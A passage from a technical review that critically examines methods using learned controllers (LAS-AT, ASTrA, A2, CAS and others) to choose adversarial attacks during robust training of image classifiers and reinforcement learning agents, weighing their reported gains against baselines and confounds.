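The second and third terms together add 0.83 points under AutoAttack. Part of that gain may come from how Jia and colleagues chose the weights for these terms. They tried nine pairs of weights and kept the one with the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 49.89%. The other eight pairs scored between 49.28% and 49.65%, so with a typical pair the extra terms would add about half a point. AutoAttack also wasn't strictly a held-out attack here, because they used its results to help choose the reward.

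Jia and colleagues varied how often the strategy network updates. PGD-10 accuracy was 53.89% with an interval of 10 steps, 53.53% with 20, 54.29% with 40 and 53.85% with 60. They adopted 40 steps, which scored highest. But there's no obvious reason for an interval of 20 to be worse than both 10 and 40, so differences of around half a point may just be noise.

### The drift towards larger ε

At the start of training, the strategy network's choices of ε cover every value from 3/255 to 15/255. It chooses small values less often as training proceeds, and by the end it mostly chooses a few large ones. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that the network learned by itself. A weak attack is enough to fool an untrained model, but as the model becomes more robust, only stronger attacks still succeed.

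A simpler explanation is that the first reward term, the loss on the adversarial example, favours large budgets throughout training, however robust the target network is. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the highest loss an attacker can reach never falls as ε grows. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) states this as a theorem. A strategy network that starts with random choices and slowly learns to prefer large ε would produce the same pattern.

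The drift may still be useful, since researchers had already hand-written schedules that move from weak attacks to strong ones. But it is poor evidence that the strategy network responds to the state of the target network. It would be better evidence if the strategy network lowered ε when the target network performed poorly, but Jia and colleagues report nothing of that kind.

### ASTrA: the same design without labels

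Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025), in *ASTrA*, apply the idea to contrastive learning, which trains a network on images that nobody has labelled. The algorithm makes two random variants ("views") of each image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, its representation, and learns to make the two views of one image similar to each other and different from the views of other images. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

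$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where z is a representation, sim measures how similar two of them are, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. An attacker can raise this loss by altering the views so that the network no longer recognises them as the same image. After this pretraining, a comparatively small amount of labelled data turns the network into a classifier.

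As in LAS-AT, the strategy network is a ResNet-18 trained with REINFORCE to choose the settings of the PGD attack for each image. These settings are ε, the step size and the number of steps, and their ranges are almost the same as in LAS-AT. The reward is the contrastive loss on the attacked views minus the contrastive loss on the clean views.

Chhipa and colleagues argue that the second part discourages attacks that harm performance on clean images, but it's hard to see how it could. Their algorithm computes the clean loss from the clean views and the target network's weights before any update, so the loss is the same whichever attack the strategy network picks. It therefore acts as a REINFORCE baseline, which may reduce the noise in the updates but can't steer the strategy network towards gentler attacks. In effect, ASTrA's reward is LAS-AT's first term alone, without a trial update or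 a fixed scoring attack.

On CIFAR-10, Chhipa and colleagues' strategy network assigned most images a budget of 7/255, 11/255 or 13/255. This is puzzling if the reward only measures how badly the attack fools the network, because the strategy network should then end up at the largest budget, 15/255. Chhipa and colleagues call the chosen values optimal, but it's also possible that REINFORCE settled early on options that happened to do well in a few noisy trials.

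### What ASTrA gained

The main comparison is with ACL, an earlier contrastive method that uses a fixed attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for two ways of turning the pretrained network into a classifier. The first freezes the network and trains a final linear layer on clean labelled images, while the second adversarially trains the whole network with labels.

| Pretraining | Linear layer only (%) | Full adversarial training (%) |
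|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 49.27 |
| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 | 50.60 |
| ASTrA | 46.40 | 50.84 |
| ASTrA, longer pretraining | 46.92 | 51.20 |

ASTrA leads ACL by almost 9 points when only the linear layer is trained, but DynACL-AIR, which is newer than ACL and has no strategy network, had already achieved most of that gain. ASTrA leads DynACL-AIR by 1.2 points in that setting and by 0.2 points with full adversarial training.

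ASTrA also differs from ACL in more than its attacks. It adds a "mixed" loss that pulls the clean and attacked views of an image together, and it uses a larger projection head, the set of layers that produces the representations during pretraining. Chhipa and colleagues tested the mixed loss and the learned attack separately. These are the AutoAttack accuracies after full adversarial training:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | STL-10 (%) |
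|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 49.27 | 23.63 | 34.85 |
| Mixed loss only | 50.04 | 24.96 | 47.05 |
| Learned attack only | 50.58 | 25.42 | 48.40 |
| Both | 50.84 | 26.10 | 49.65 |

When added to the mixed loss, the learned attack gains 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on STL-10 (another set of images in ten classes). The STL-10 result is odd because the mixed loss or the learned attack alone closes more than 12 of the 15 points between ACL and the full method. Both may fix the same weakness in ACL, or the ACL figure, which came from an earlier paper, may reflect some other difference in the set-up.

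Adding the learned attack to methods that already work well is a cleaner test. Under AutoAttack, it raised DynACL's accuracy from 50.54% to 51.92% and that of RoCL, an older method, from 47.88% to 49.10%. These gains of 1.2 to 1.4 points are close to what LAS-AT achieved with labels.

### Did ASTrA beat random attacks?

Chhipa and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learning the attack strategy helps. With a linear layer on top, ACL scored 37.65% under AutoAttack with its usual fixed attack, 38.21% with ε drawn at random for each image, and 38.40% with a hand-written schedule. ASTrA, which learns the strategy, scored 46.40%.

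The 8-point gain attributed to learning also includes the effects of the mixed loss and the larger projection head, because the random and scheduled attacks ran inside ACL, apparently without either change. Varying the attack without learning added about half a point. A fair comparison would keep everything in ASTrA and replace only the strategy network with random draws.

In a different experiment, Chhipa and colleagues varied the strategy network's learning rate and measured AutoAttack accuracy after full adversarial training. Accuracy was 50.84% at a learning rate of 0.1, the value they adopted, and 47.65% at 0.001. A strategy network that learns a hundred times more slowly should stay much closer to its initial, more or less arbitrary choices, so this suggests that learning adds about 3 points. But 47.65% is also lower than the 49.27% that ACL gets with a fixed attack, so arbitrary variation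 seems to do harm here. That is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, where it helped slightly.

Stranger still, accuracy with a linear layer fell from 46.40% to 37.90%, about the level of ACL, when Chhipa and colleagues reduced the options for the step size from six values to three (1, 3 and 5). Yet Jia and colleagues found that the step size makes hardly any difference to training once it exceeds 2. Offering only four options for ε, or only four for the number of steps, lowered accuracy almost as much. It isn't clear why removing some options for a single setting would eliminate nearly all of ASTrA's advantage, including the part that comes from the mixed loss. Until someone explains or reproduces these results, ASTrA's larger gains deserve less weight than the 1.2 to 1.4 points it added to existing methods.

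### A2: learning the attack by gradient descent

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, also tailor the attack to each image but avoid REINFORCE. Their method keeps ε fixed at 8/255 and learns what to do within that budget. An attack consists of ten cells in a row, and each cell makes one move with two parts:

- The type of move comes from a list of seven. Four of them follow the gradient (using its sign or its actual values, with or without momentum from earlier steps), two add random noise, and one does nothing.
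- The size of the move is a weighted average of five step sizes, each ten times larger than the one before.

Ordinary PGD is the special case in which every cell uses the gradient's sign and the same step size. The option to do nothing lets the attack stop early without changing the number of cells. Even ignoring step sizes, ten cells allow 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 280 million.

In each cell, a small learned module scores every option by comparing the current gradient with a learned description of that option. The step size is a weighted average, so it changes smoothly with the scores. The type of move is a discrete choice, which would normally block the gradient. Xu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores and then applies a softmax that makes one option dominate. Because all the randomness comes from the added noise, the output still varies smoothly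 with the scores and a gradient can pass through. The attacker then learns by gradient ascent on the target network's loss, alongside the target network.

A gradient indicates how each score should change, whereas REINFORCE uses only a measure of how well one sampled strategy did. The tradeoff is that A2's attacker has a narrower goal, which is to maximise the current loss. This again corresponds to LAS-AT's first term, but A2's objective doesn't measure whether training on the attack improves the model.

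The learned attack, A2, is slightly stronger than PGD. Against a network trained with TRADES and AWP, ten steps of PGD left 60.22% of the test images correctly classified, and ten steps of A2 left 59.67%. A 20-step version of A2 with larger moves left 59.34%, just below the 59.49% that 100 steps of PGD left.

Training on these attacks gave the following results with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant of adversarial training that concentrates on misclassified images.

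| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 47.04 |
| with A2 | 84.54 | 54.68 | 48.36 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 53.08 |
| with A2 | 85.54 | 59.84 | 55.03 |
| MART | 84.17 | 57.88 | 51.10 |
| with A2 | 84.53 | 59.57 | 52.38 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 58.14 | 54.04 |
| with A2 | 87.54 | 59.50 | 54.86 |

A2 raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 to 2 points, but two of the baselines are weak. Jia and colleagues measured 51.69% for PGD training with a fixed attack on the same architecture, which is higher than the result for PGD training with A2. TRADES does better with A2 than with LAS, but Xu and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, and Pang and colleagues had already reached 54.64% with TRADES at that value. A2 adds 0.4 points to that figure. The 0.8-point gain over AWP is probably the fairest estimate of what A2 contributes.

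With a smaller network, A2 had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. It raised the best PGD-20 accuracy of PGD training from 52.79% to 52.96%, and that of AWP from 55.39% to 55.71%. The gain was much larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where PGD training improved from 53.36% to 56.76%.

### Stronger attacks, varied attacks or learned ones

LAS-AT can train with an ε almost twice as large as the usual one, so perhaps any stronger attack would have done as well. Jia and colleagues checked this for AWP with ResNet-18:

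| Training attack | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255, 10 steps | 80.72 | 55.33 | 49.44 |
| ε = 15/255, 10 steps | 66.73 | 52.24 | 47.03 |
| ε = 8/255, 15 steps | 80.13 | 55.82 | 49.62 |
| Chosen by LAS | 83.03 | 56.45 | 50.77 |

Using the largest budget for every image is clearly harmful, and extra steps help very little. But 15/255 is an extreme choice, since LAS-AT uses it for only some images, some of the time. A fixed budget of 10/255 or 11/255 would have been a more demanding comparison. The closest evidence is in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which found that training with budgets 10% and 20% above 8/255 improved robustness only marginally. Larger budgets can help when the training method is designed for them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation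 Bounds* (2022) describes a method that targets budgets such as 16/255 and also improves robustness at 8/255. But raising ε alone doesn't explain LAS-AT's gain.

Variation in attack strength is a more plausible explanation for LAS-AT's gains. LAS-AT mixes weak and strong attacks and shifts towards strong ones over time, and a much simpler rule could do both. Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with three hand-written schedules, but they took the schedules' figures from an older paper with weaker training overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether a schedule trained equally well would match LAS-AT. LAS-AT reached 55.61% under PGD-20, against 49.86% for the best schedule. Ordinary PGD training scored 45.8% in the older paper, while PGD training with a fixed attack reached 55.08% in Jia and colleagues' own main experiments. Nearly all of LAS-AT's apparent advantage over the schedules therefore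 comes from better training in general.

Jia and colleagues also compared LAS-AT with random search and with two methods that learn settings from other rewards, all over the same ranges. LAS-AT did best under every attack. The two learned methods used the same strategy network and differed only in the reward, so their results indicate that the choice of reward matters. The comparison with random search is harder to interpret. It would test whether variety is enough only if the search drew a new strategy for each image, and Jia and colleagues don't explain whether it did that or looked for one good strategy to use throughout.

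Fixed rules can also adapt ε to each image. Fakorede and colleagues start from the margin m, the probability that the model gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. They set

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{c\,m}$$

where c is a constant. With c at 0.5 (a value chosen here for illustration), an image that the model classifies confidently, with a margin of 0.8, gets a budget of about 11.9/255. A misclassified image with a margin of −0.4 gets about 6.5/255. The reasoning is that a small change already does plenty of damage to a vulnerable image, while a secure one needs a larger change before the model learns anything from it. Fakorede and colleagues report that the rule improves PGD training, TRADES and MART, including against strong attacks, and it has no second network to train.

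Hand-made rules for setting each image's budget don't always improve robustness. In *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Balaji and colleagues (2019) raised or lowered each image's budget depending on whether PGD could still fool the model, and the average settled at about 11/255. This improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but Fakorede and colleagues point out that its reported accuracy under PGD was lower than that of standard adversarial training. They also note that MMA, another method that adapts ε to each image, failed to beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. A learned strategy that gains 1 to 2 points has therefore done better than some hand-made rules.

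It is unknown whether LAS-AT's strategy network has learned anything like the margin rule. Jia and colleagues plot the chosen ε for three randomly selected images, and it rises during training for all three, but a schedule that ignored the images would also produce a rise. They don't report which kinds of image receive large budgets. A simple experiment could separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of matching attacks to images. It would train a strategy network as usual, but shuffle the chosen strategies among the images in each batch before running PGD. The target network would then face the same mix of attacks at every stage, with no connection between image and attack. If robust accuracy stayed the same, the strategy network would only be finding a schedule for ε, and using a lot of computation to do it.

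## Controllers that set the perturbation size or pick the attack type

LAS-AT's strategy network chooses three attack settings for every image. A controller can also make a narrower choice, such as the size of each image's perturbation, or a broader one, such as which of 21 kinds of attack the target network should train on next. The two image methods below do not use a separate scoring attack in their rewards, so only the final tests can show whether the controller made the target network more robust.

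### Stopping each image just short of the boundary

Nie, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*, argue that a fixed ε is too large for images that already lie close to the decision boundary. Training on a version of such an image that has been pushed far past the boundary forces the network to move the boundary, which lowers clean accuracy. They therefore alter each image just enough to bring it to the boundary's edge. The target network still classifies the ideal training image correctly, but only barely, so the image isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition.

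Their algorithm computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves along its sign as FGSM does. The only open question is how far to move, and the controller finds the distance by trial and error:

- The state is four numbers: the probability that the target network gives the correct class, the highest probability it gives any other class, the total ε so far, and the size of the last step. The controller never receives the image itself.
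- The action is an amount to add to the total ε or take away from it.
- The reward depends on the margin m between those two probabilities. If m falls in a narrow target band next to zero, the controller earns a positive constant P and the search ends. Otherwise, the reward is −1/(1 + e^(−|m|)).

The penalty for a miss is between −0.5 and −0.73, so it hardly depends on how bad the miss was. Each extra attempt therefore reduces the controller's reward by a roughly constant amount.

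In this invented example, an image starts with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06, a margin of 0.84. The controller adds 6/255 to the perturbation, and the margin falls to 0.30, for a reward of −0.57. It adds another 2/255 and overshoots to −0.05, for a reward of −0.51. It then subtracts 0.5/255, which brings the margin to 0.06, and receives a reward of P. Nie and colleagues set P to 10 in their main test. Extreme values of P ruin the controller's training. The algorithm caps the total perturbation at ε, so images far from the boundary get ε.

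Each image is a short episode in which the controller makes a sequence of decisions. The controller learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm suited to actions that can take any value in a range. An actor network proposes actions, a critic network estimates their total future reward, and a bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. The target network changes as it trains, which gradually makes the controller less accurate. When the share of images that land in the band drops below 90% over ten batches, the algorithm retrains the controller.

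This reward doesn't measure robustness. It involves no scoring attack, so the controller can't exploit a weak one, but the controller also gets no signal if training on near-boundary images is a poor choice.

### Hit rate on MNIST

Nie and colleagues first tested the search alone, on a fixed MNIST classifier that correctly classified 9,914 of the 10,000 test images. They counted an image as a hit if its margin ended between 0 and 0.1. They compared the controller with fixed-size steps and with binary search, which repeatedly halves the range containing the boundary.

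| Method | Maximum steps | Average calculations per image | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps of 0.03 | 10 | 9.7 | 7.14 |
| Fixed steps of 0.01 | 30 | 27.4 | 20.32 |
| Binary search | 5 | 4.6 | 41.36 |
| Binary search | 10 | 6.0 | 85.17 |
| Controller | 5 | 3.3 | 88.41 |
| Controller | 10 | 3.6 | 96.82 |

The controller is more accurate and faster than binary search, but it also has more information. Binary search uses only whether the classifier is right or wrong, whereas the controller receives the two probabilities. The standard secant method could use the same information without learning. It draws a straight line through the last two margins and jumps to the point where the line crosses zero. Nie and colleagues didn't test any such method, although they concede that reinforcement learning may not be the only way to model how the margin depends on the step.

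The count of calculations also excludes the controller's own computation. With two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the actor needs about a million multiplications per step, more than the small MNIST classifier needs. This overhead would be negligible compared with the computation for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### A lead under PGD-10 that disappears under PGD-50

For the full training runs, Nie and colleagues used a ResNet-18 variant. They also borrowed a penalty from an earlier one-step method, to avoid the loss of robustness to PGD that Mądry and colleagues saw in FGSM training. The penalty grows when the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy point in different directions. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

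| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, ε = 8/255 | 80.86 | 52.05 | 51.16 | 50.74 |
| One step with penalty, ε = 8/255 | 81.80 | 50.83 | 49.04 | 48.14 |
| Controller, maximum ε = 8/255 | 87.52 | 50.86 | 46.60 | 44.03 |
| Controller, maximum ε = 10/255 | 85.80 | 55.73 | 52.09 | 49.78 |
| MMA, maximum ε = 20/255 | 84.36 | 54.94 | 52.87 | 51.69 |

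With a maximum perturbation size of 10/255, the network trained with the controller beats the PGD-10-trained network by 3.7 points under PGD-10 but loses by 1.0 point under PGD-50. A one-point difference between two training runs could be luck, but the 4.6-point swing can't be, because both tests attack the same two trained networks. Going from 10 to 50 steps lowers the controller-trained network's accuracy by 6.0 points. It lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, so ten steps had already found most of the adversarial examples that PGD can find against that network. The controller-trained network's accuracy was still falling between 20 and 50 steps, so its 49.78% under PGD-50 is probably well above its true robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues report no results under AutoAttack.

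The two middle rows with ε = 8/255 isolate the effect of the controller better, since both networks train on one-step attacks with the penalty. The controller's network has almost 6 points higher clean accuracy, and the two are equally robust under PGD-10. Under PGD-50, however, the controller's network is 4 points worse. Adjusting the perturbation for each image seems to have raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and PGD-10 didn't reveal the reduction.

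The controller's lead under PGD-10 also depends on its larger maximum perturbation size. With the maximum at 8/255, the baseline's budget, the controller does worse than PGD-10 training under all three attacks. The baseline isn't especially strong either, as Pang and colleagues had reached 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 with a ResNet-18.

On SVHN, the controller's network does worse. With a maximum perturbation of 10/255, it scores 56.45% under PGD-10 and 45.46% under PGD-50, while PGD-10 training scores 59.77% and 57.20%. The controller beats one-step training with a fixed ε by 3.5 points under PGD-10 but loses to it by 2.5 points under PGD-50. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that PGD searches the space of adversarial examples more broadly than their method does. Their controller chooses the size of the perturbation but not its direction, so the target network trains only on points along a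 single line from each image.

### A2P: adjusting the strength with a formula

A simple formula can also adjust attack strength during training, without a learned controller. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, propose one called A2P for simulated robots. The model they want to make robust is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and the attacker is a second agent that interferes with its movements. If the agent chooses action a and the attacker chooses ā, the robot carries out the mixture

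$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,\bar a$$

Here ε is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not a pixel budget. A2P starts it at 0.1 and updates it from the distance d between the two actions. It keeps a moving average d̄ of past distances and sets

$$\varepsilon\leftarrow\varepsilon+c\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma\big(|\bar d-d|\big)$$

where c is a constant. If σ is the usual sigmoid function, every update moves ε by between 0.5c and c, however small the change in distance.

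Liu and colleagues describe this as matching the attack to the agent's current performance, but the formula uses only the distance between the actions. They also write that the attack should weaken when the attacker's action is close to the agent's, yet the formula increases ε when the distance is below the average, strengthening the attack.

They trained agents on four simulated walking and running tasks and then changed the robots' mass and friction in 121 combinations per task. A2P did better than training without an attacker and training with a fixed ε, and in a separate comparison it also beat a randomly chosen ε. This suggests that some adaptation helps, but one of their other experiments casts doubt on how much. They varied β, the weight that the moving average gives to its old value, on the Hopper task:

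| β | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,678 | 1,590 |
| 0.5 | 3,043 | 2,621 |
| 1 | 2,972 | 2,566 |

When β is 1, the average stays at its starting value of zero. The distance is then always above the average, so ε can only fall until it reaches zero, which switches the attacker off. If the code follows the published formula, an agent that trained mostly without an attacker did almost as well as the best A2P agent. The 55-point difference under attack is small compared with the standard deviations of around 800.

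### A critic that predicts what an attack will cost

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) again uses a learned controller, this time one that predicts performance. The right attack strength depends on where the agent is, and the paper's motivating example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent can learn from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack on the bridge makes the task impossible, so it learns nothing.

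They train a critic network to predict the agent's total future reward for each attack strength η in the current state. The attack must preserve a fraction α of the gap between the worst case and no attack:

$$Q(\eta)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{none}}-Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 10,000 without an attack and 2,000 under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave a reward of at least 6,800. The algorithm tries 40 candidate strengths and sets the limit at the largest that meets this condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually from below the limit, so the critic also gets data on other strengths.

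On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, agents trained at one fixed strength coped with attacks of about that strength but not with much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths helped agents cope with a wider range, and letting the critic choose the strengths, with α = 0.6, gave higher rewards at every tested strength, including zero. The evidence is limited to one task with three training runs per setting, and α = 0.6 was the best of several values. Still, the critic directly estimates how much harm an attack will do, unlike A2P's distance rule, and here it clearly beat random variation. Jia and colleagues left that comparison unresolved for images.

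### How training on one kind of attack affects the others

The controllers described so far all keep the type of attack fixed and vary its settings. *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has the controller choose the type. The method, CAS, takes a network already robust to one attack and fine-tunes it (continues its training briefly) on 21. Three of these limit the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the change to the image. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Another 17 are "semantic" attacks, which add adversarially chosen versions of effects such as fog, snow, blur, wood grain or JPEG artefacts. The last limits the change by a learned measure of how different two images look to people.

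Such a mixture is hard to train on because gains against one attack can cause losses against another. Wang and colleagues measured this for 11 of the attacks. They took a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs, and recorded how its robust accuracy changed under all 11. Averaging each row of the resulting matrix gives the overall effect of training on one attack:

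| Attack used for fine-tuning | Average change in robust accuracy over 11 attacks (points) |
|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +6.5 |
| ℓ1 | +5.3 |
| ℓ∞ | +2.8 |
| ℓ2 | +1.8 |
| Elastic distortion | −0.3 |
| JPEG | −0.5 |
| Fog | −2.0 |
| Snow | −3.4 |
| Pixel | −4.6 |
| Blur | −9.0 |
| Wood grain | −10.8 |

For seven of the 11 attacks, training on the attack lowered average robustness, even though the average includes that attack. The effects were also asymmetric. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 7.7 points, while training on ℓ2 attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 10.5 points.

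However, the matrix probably mixes up the effect of each attack with the order of training. Wang and colleagues call the procedure sequential, and each round apparently continued from the previous round's network. Gabor noise came after wood grain, pixel and snow, all of which had lowered average robustness. Training on it raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 26 points, which would be very surprising for a network fresh from ℓ∞ training but is plausible for one regaining robustness it had lost in earlier rounds.

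Wang and colleagues also explain mathematically why long stretches on one attack do harm. Let g be the gradient of the average loss over two attacks, and suppose that training on one of them moves the weights by Δθ. To second order, the average loss changes by at most

$$-\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\,\lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where ψ is the angle between g and the gradient for the attack in use, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. If ψ is below 90°, the first term is a gain in proportion to the distance moved, and the second is a possible loss in proportion to its square. The bound guarantees an improvement only while the distance stays below 2‖g‖cos ψ/λ. Short turns on each attack are therefore safer than long ones. This argument supports frequent switching, but it doesn't require a learned rule for choosing the next attack.

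### How CAS chooses the next attack

CAS treats each attack as one arm of a bandit and picks one at every training step. The reward for attack v has two parts. The first is the recent progress against v itself:

$$R_v^{\text{self}}=-\,w_v\cdot\text{slope}\big(\log L_v\big)$$

L_v is the target network's loss under attack v, and the slope is that of a line fitted to its most recent values. The user sets w_v, the importance weight. The logarithm puts attacks with large and small losses on the same scale.

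The second part estimates how training on v affected the other attacks:

$$R_v^{\text{tradeoff}}=\sum_{k\ne v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}}$$

For each other attack k, CAS compares the losses at its two most recent turns and divides the change among the attacks that ran in between, in proportion to n_{v,k}, the number of those turns that went to attack v. Suppose three ℓ2 turns and one blur turn came between two fog turns, and the fog loss rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The logarithm of the earlier loss over the later one is −0.18, so with a weight of 1, ℓ2 gets −0.14 and blur gets −0.05. Blur may have caused all the damage, but a single interval isn't enough to separate the effects of the two attacks. CAS relies on the errors averaging out as the mix of attacks varies.

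The sampling score adds an exploration term from the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard bandit method:

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

R_v is the sum of the two rewards, N_v is the number of times CAS has chosen v, and α is 10 in the main experiments. After 2,100 steps, the second term is 0.39 for an attack with 100 turns and 0.78 for one with only 25. Standard UCB always picks the option with the highest score. CAS instead draws at random, with probabilities

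$$\pi_v=\frac{w_v\tilde R_v}{\sum_j w_j\tilde R_j}$$

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gave each of the three norm-based attacks a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 attacks a weight of 1. If all scores were equal, half of the training steps would use norm-based attacks.

This isn't strictly a bandit problem, since every step changes the network and therefore the later rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use a sliding window of recent losses to track the changes.

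### CAS against simpler sampling rules

The two main competing methods also train on one attack per step. SAT draws attacks at random with fixed probabilities, and E-AT makes an attack more likely when the network's accuracy under it is low. The table gives averages over five runs, with the network's accuracy under each attack weighted by that attack's importance.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Before fine-tuning (%) | SAT (%) | E-AT (%) | CAS (%) |
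|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 82.90 | 84.62 | 83.56 | 85.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 33.51 | 51.41 | 51.50 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 48.00 | 57.92 | 57.40 | 58.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 16.61 | 27.53 | 27.62 | 27.99 |
| SVHN | Clean | 80.40 | 93.32 | 92.06 | 93.86 |
| SVHN | Robust | 40.20 | 55.91 | 56.32 | 57.76 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on the 21 attacks rather than from how CAS chooses among them. On CIFAR-10, choosing attacks at random raises robust accuracy by 17.9 points, and CAS adds another 0.4. This extra gain is about one standard deviation between runs, so it could be chance. It also combines a 1.7-point gain over SAT on the semantic attacks with a 0.9-point loss on the norm-based ones. The gain on SVHN is more convincing, at 1.4 points over E-AT with standard deviations of about 0.7.

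CAS's advantage appears to come from the trade-off reward. Without it, robust accuracy falls to 51.42% on CIFAR-10, 27.54% on CIFAR-100 and 55.77% on SVHN, almost exactly the same as SAT, which chooses attacks at random. Removing the exploration term lowers robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Knowing how attacks interfere with one another therefore seems to help a little, while tracking each attack's own progress has no measurable benefit.

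### Attacks outside the list

Wang and colleagues present CAS as a defence against "unforeseen" attacks, but they mean attacks the network didn't face before fine-tuning. All 21 attacks appear in both the fine-tuning and the main test, so those results don't show how CAS performs against a new kind of attack.

One of their experiments comes closer. They divided the 18 non-norm attacks into six groups of three and added the groups to the training list one by one. Average robustness over all attacks rose as the list grew. But robustness to the third group (glitch, kaleidoscope and blur) and the fifth (prison, whirlpool and polka dots) improved clearly when each was added, which suggests that training on the attacks already in the list had not covered them.

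They also ran CAS on *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark that tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. CAS trains on close relatives of seven of these attacks, but not of ReColor, which shifts the colours of individual pixels, or StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances. The benchmark's main score, the competitiveness ratio, divides the model's accuracy on each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack, then averages the results and multiplies by 100.

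| Architecture | Rival method | Attacks the rival trained on | Rival's score | CAS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | None | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | E-AT | Norm-based | 52.17 | 51.89 |
| WRN-28-10 | MNG-AC | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | PAT | One perceptual attack | 58.49 | 57.17 |

CAS trails its rivals on three of the four architectures, although those rivals trained on far fewer kinds of attack. In its favour, CAS used much less computation than MNG-AC and PAT. But the results give little reason to think that a long list of training attacks, or a clever way of choosing from it, produces general robustness. Wang and colleagues report only the average ratio, so readers can't tell how CAS did against ReColor and StAdv.

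An average can also look good when a model has almost no defence against one of the attacks. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defences and found a best average ratio of 67.76, but the best ratio was 3.30 when they scored each defence on its worst attack. Wang and colleagues give no worst-case figure for CAS.

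## Tuning learning rates and loss weights

The controllers in the last two sections choose the attack, while the learning rate and loss weights determine how the target network learns from it. A limited search found no published case of reinforcement learning setting either one in adversarial training. The evidence on learned learning rates therefore comes from ordinary training, and the evidence on loss weights from adversarial training tuned with simpler searches or hand-written schedules.

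### Learning a formula for the learning rate

Daniel, Taylor and Nowozin (2016), in *Learning Step Size Controllers for Robust Neural Network Training*, wanted a controller that would work on new networks without retuning. Its inputs measure how much the training examples disagree. If example i has loss f_i, a planned weight update Δθ should change that loss by about ∇f_i · Δθ. The first statistic is the logarithm of the variance of these predicted changes, which is high when an update would affect some examples much more than others. The second is the logarithm of the variance of the current losses. The controller keeps a running average of each statistic and an estimate of how noisy it is. These four numbers and a constant form a vector z, and the controller computes

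$$\text{learning rate}=e^{\phi\cdot z}$$

Reinforcement learning chooses φ, the five coefficients of the formula that sets the learning rate. The algorithm draws φ at random from a distribution, trains a small network from start to finish with the resulting formula, and records the reward. After 20 runs, it shifts the distribution by a limited amount towards the values that produced higher rewards. This is a bandit problem because the algorithm makes one choice per run, even though the learning rate changes at every update. Daniel and colleagues preferred this approach to step-by-step reinforcement learning because the statistics are noisy and don't fully describe the state of training, and because a change in the learning rate can have effects much later.

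The reward is the average fall in the logarithm of the error E over S updates:

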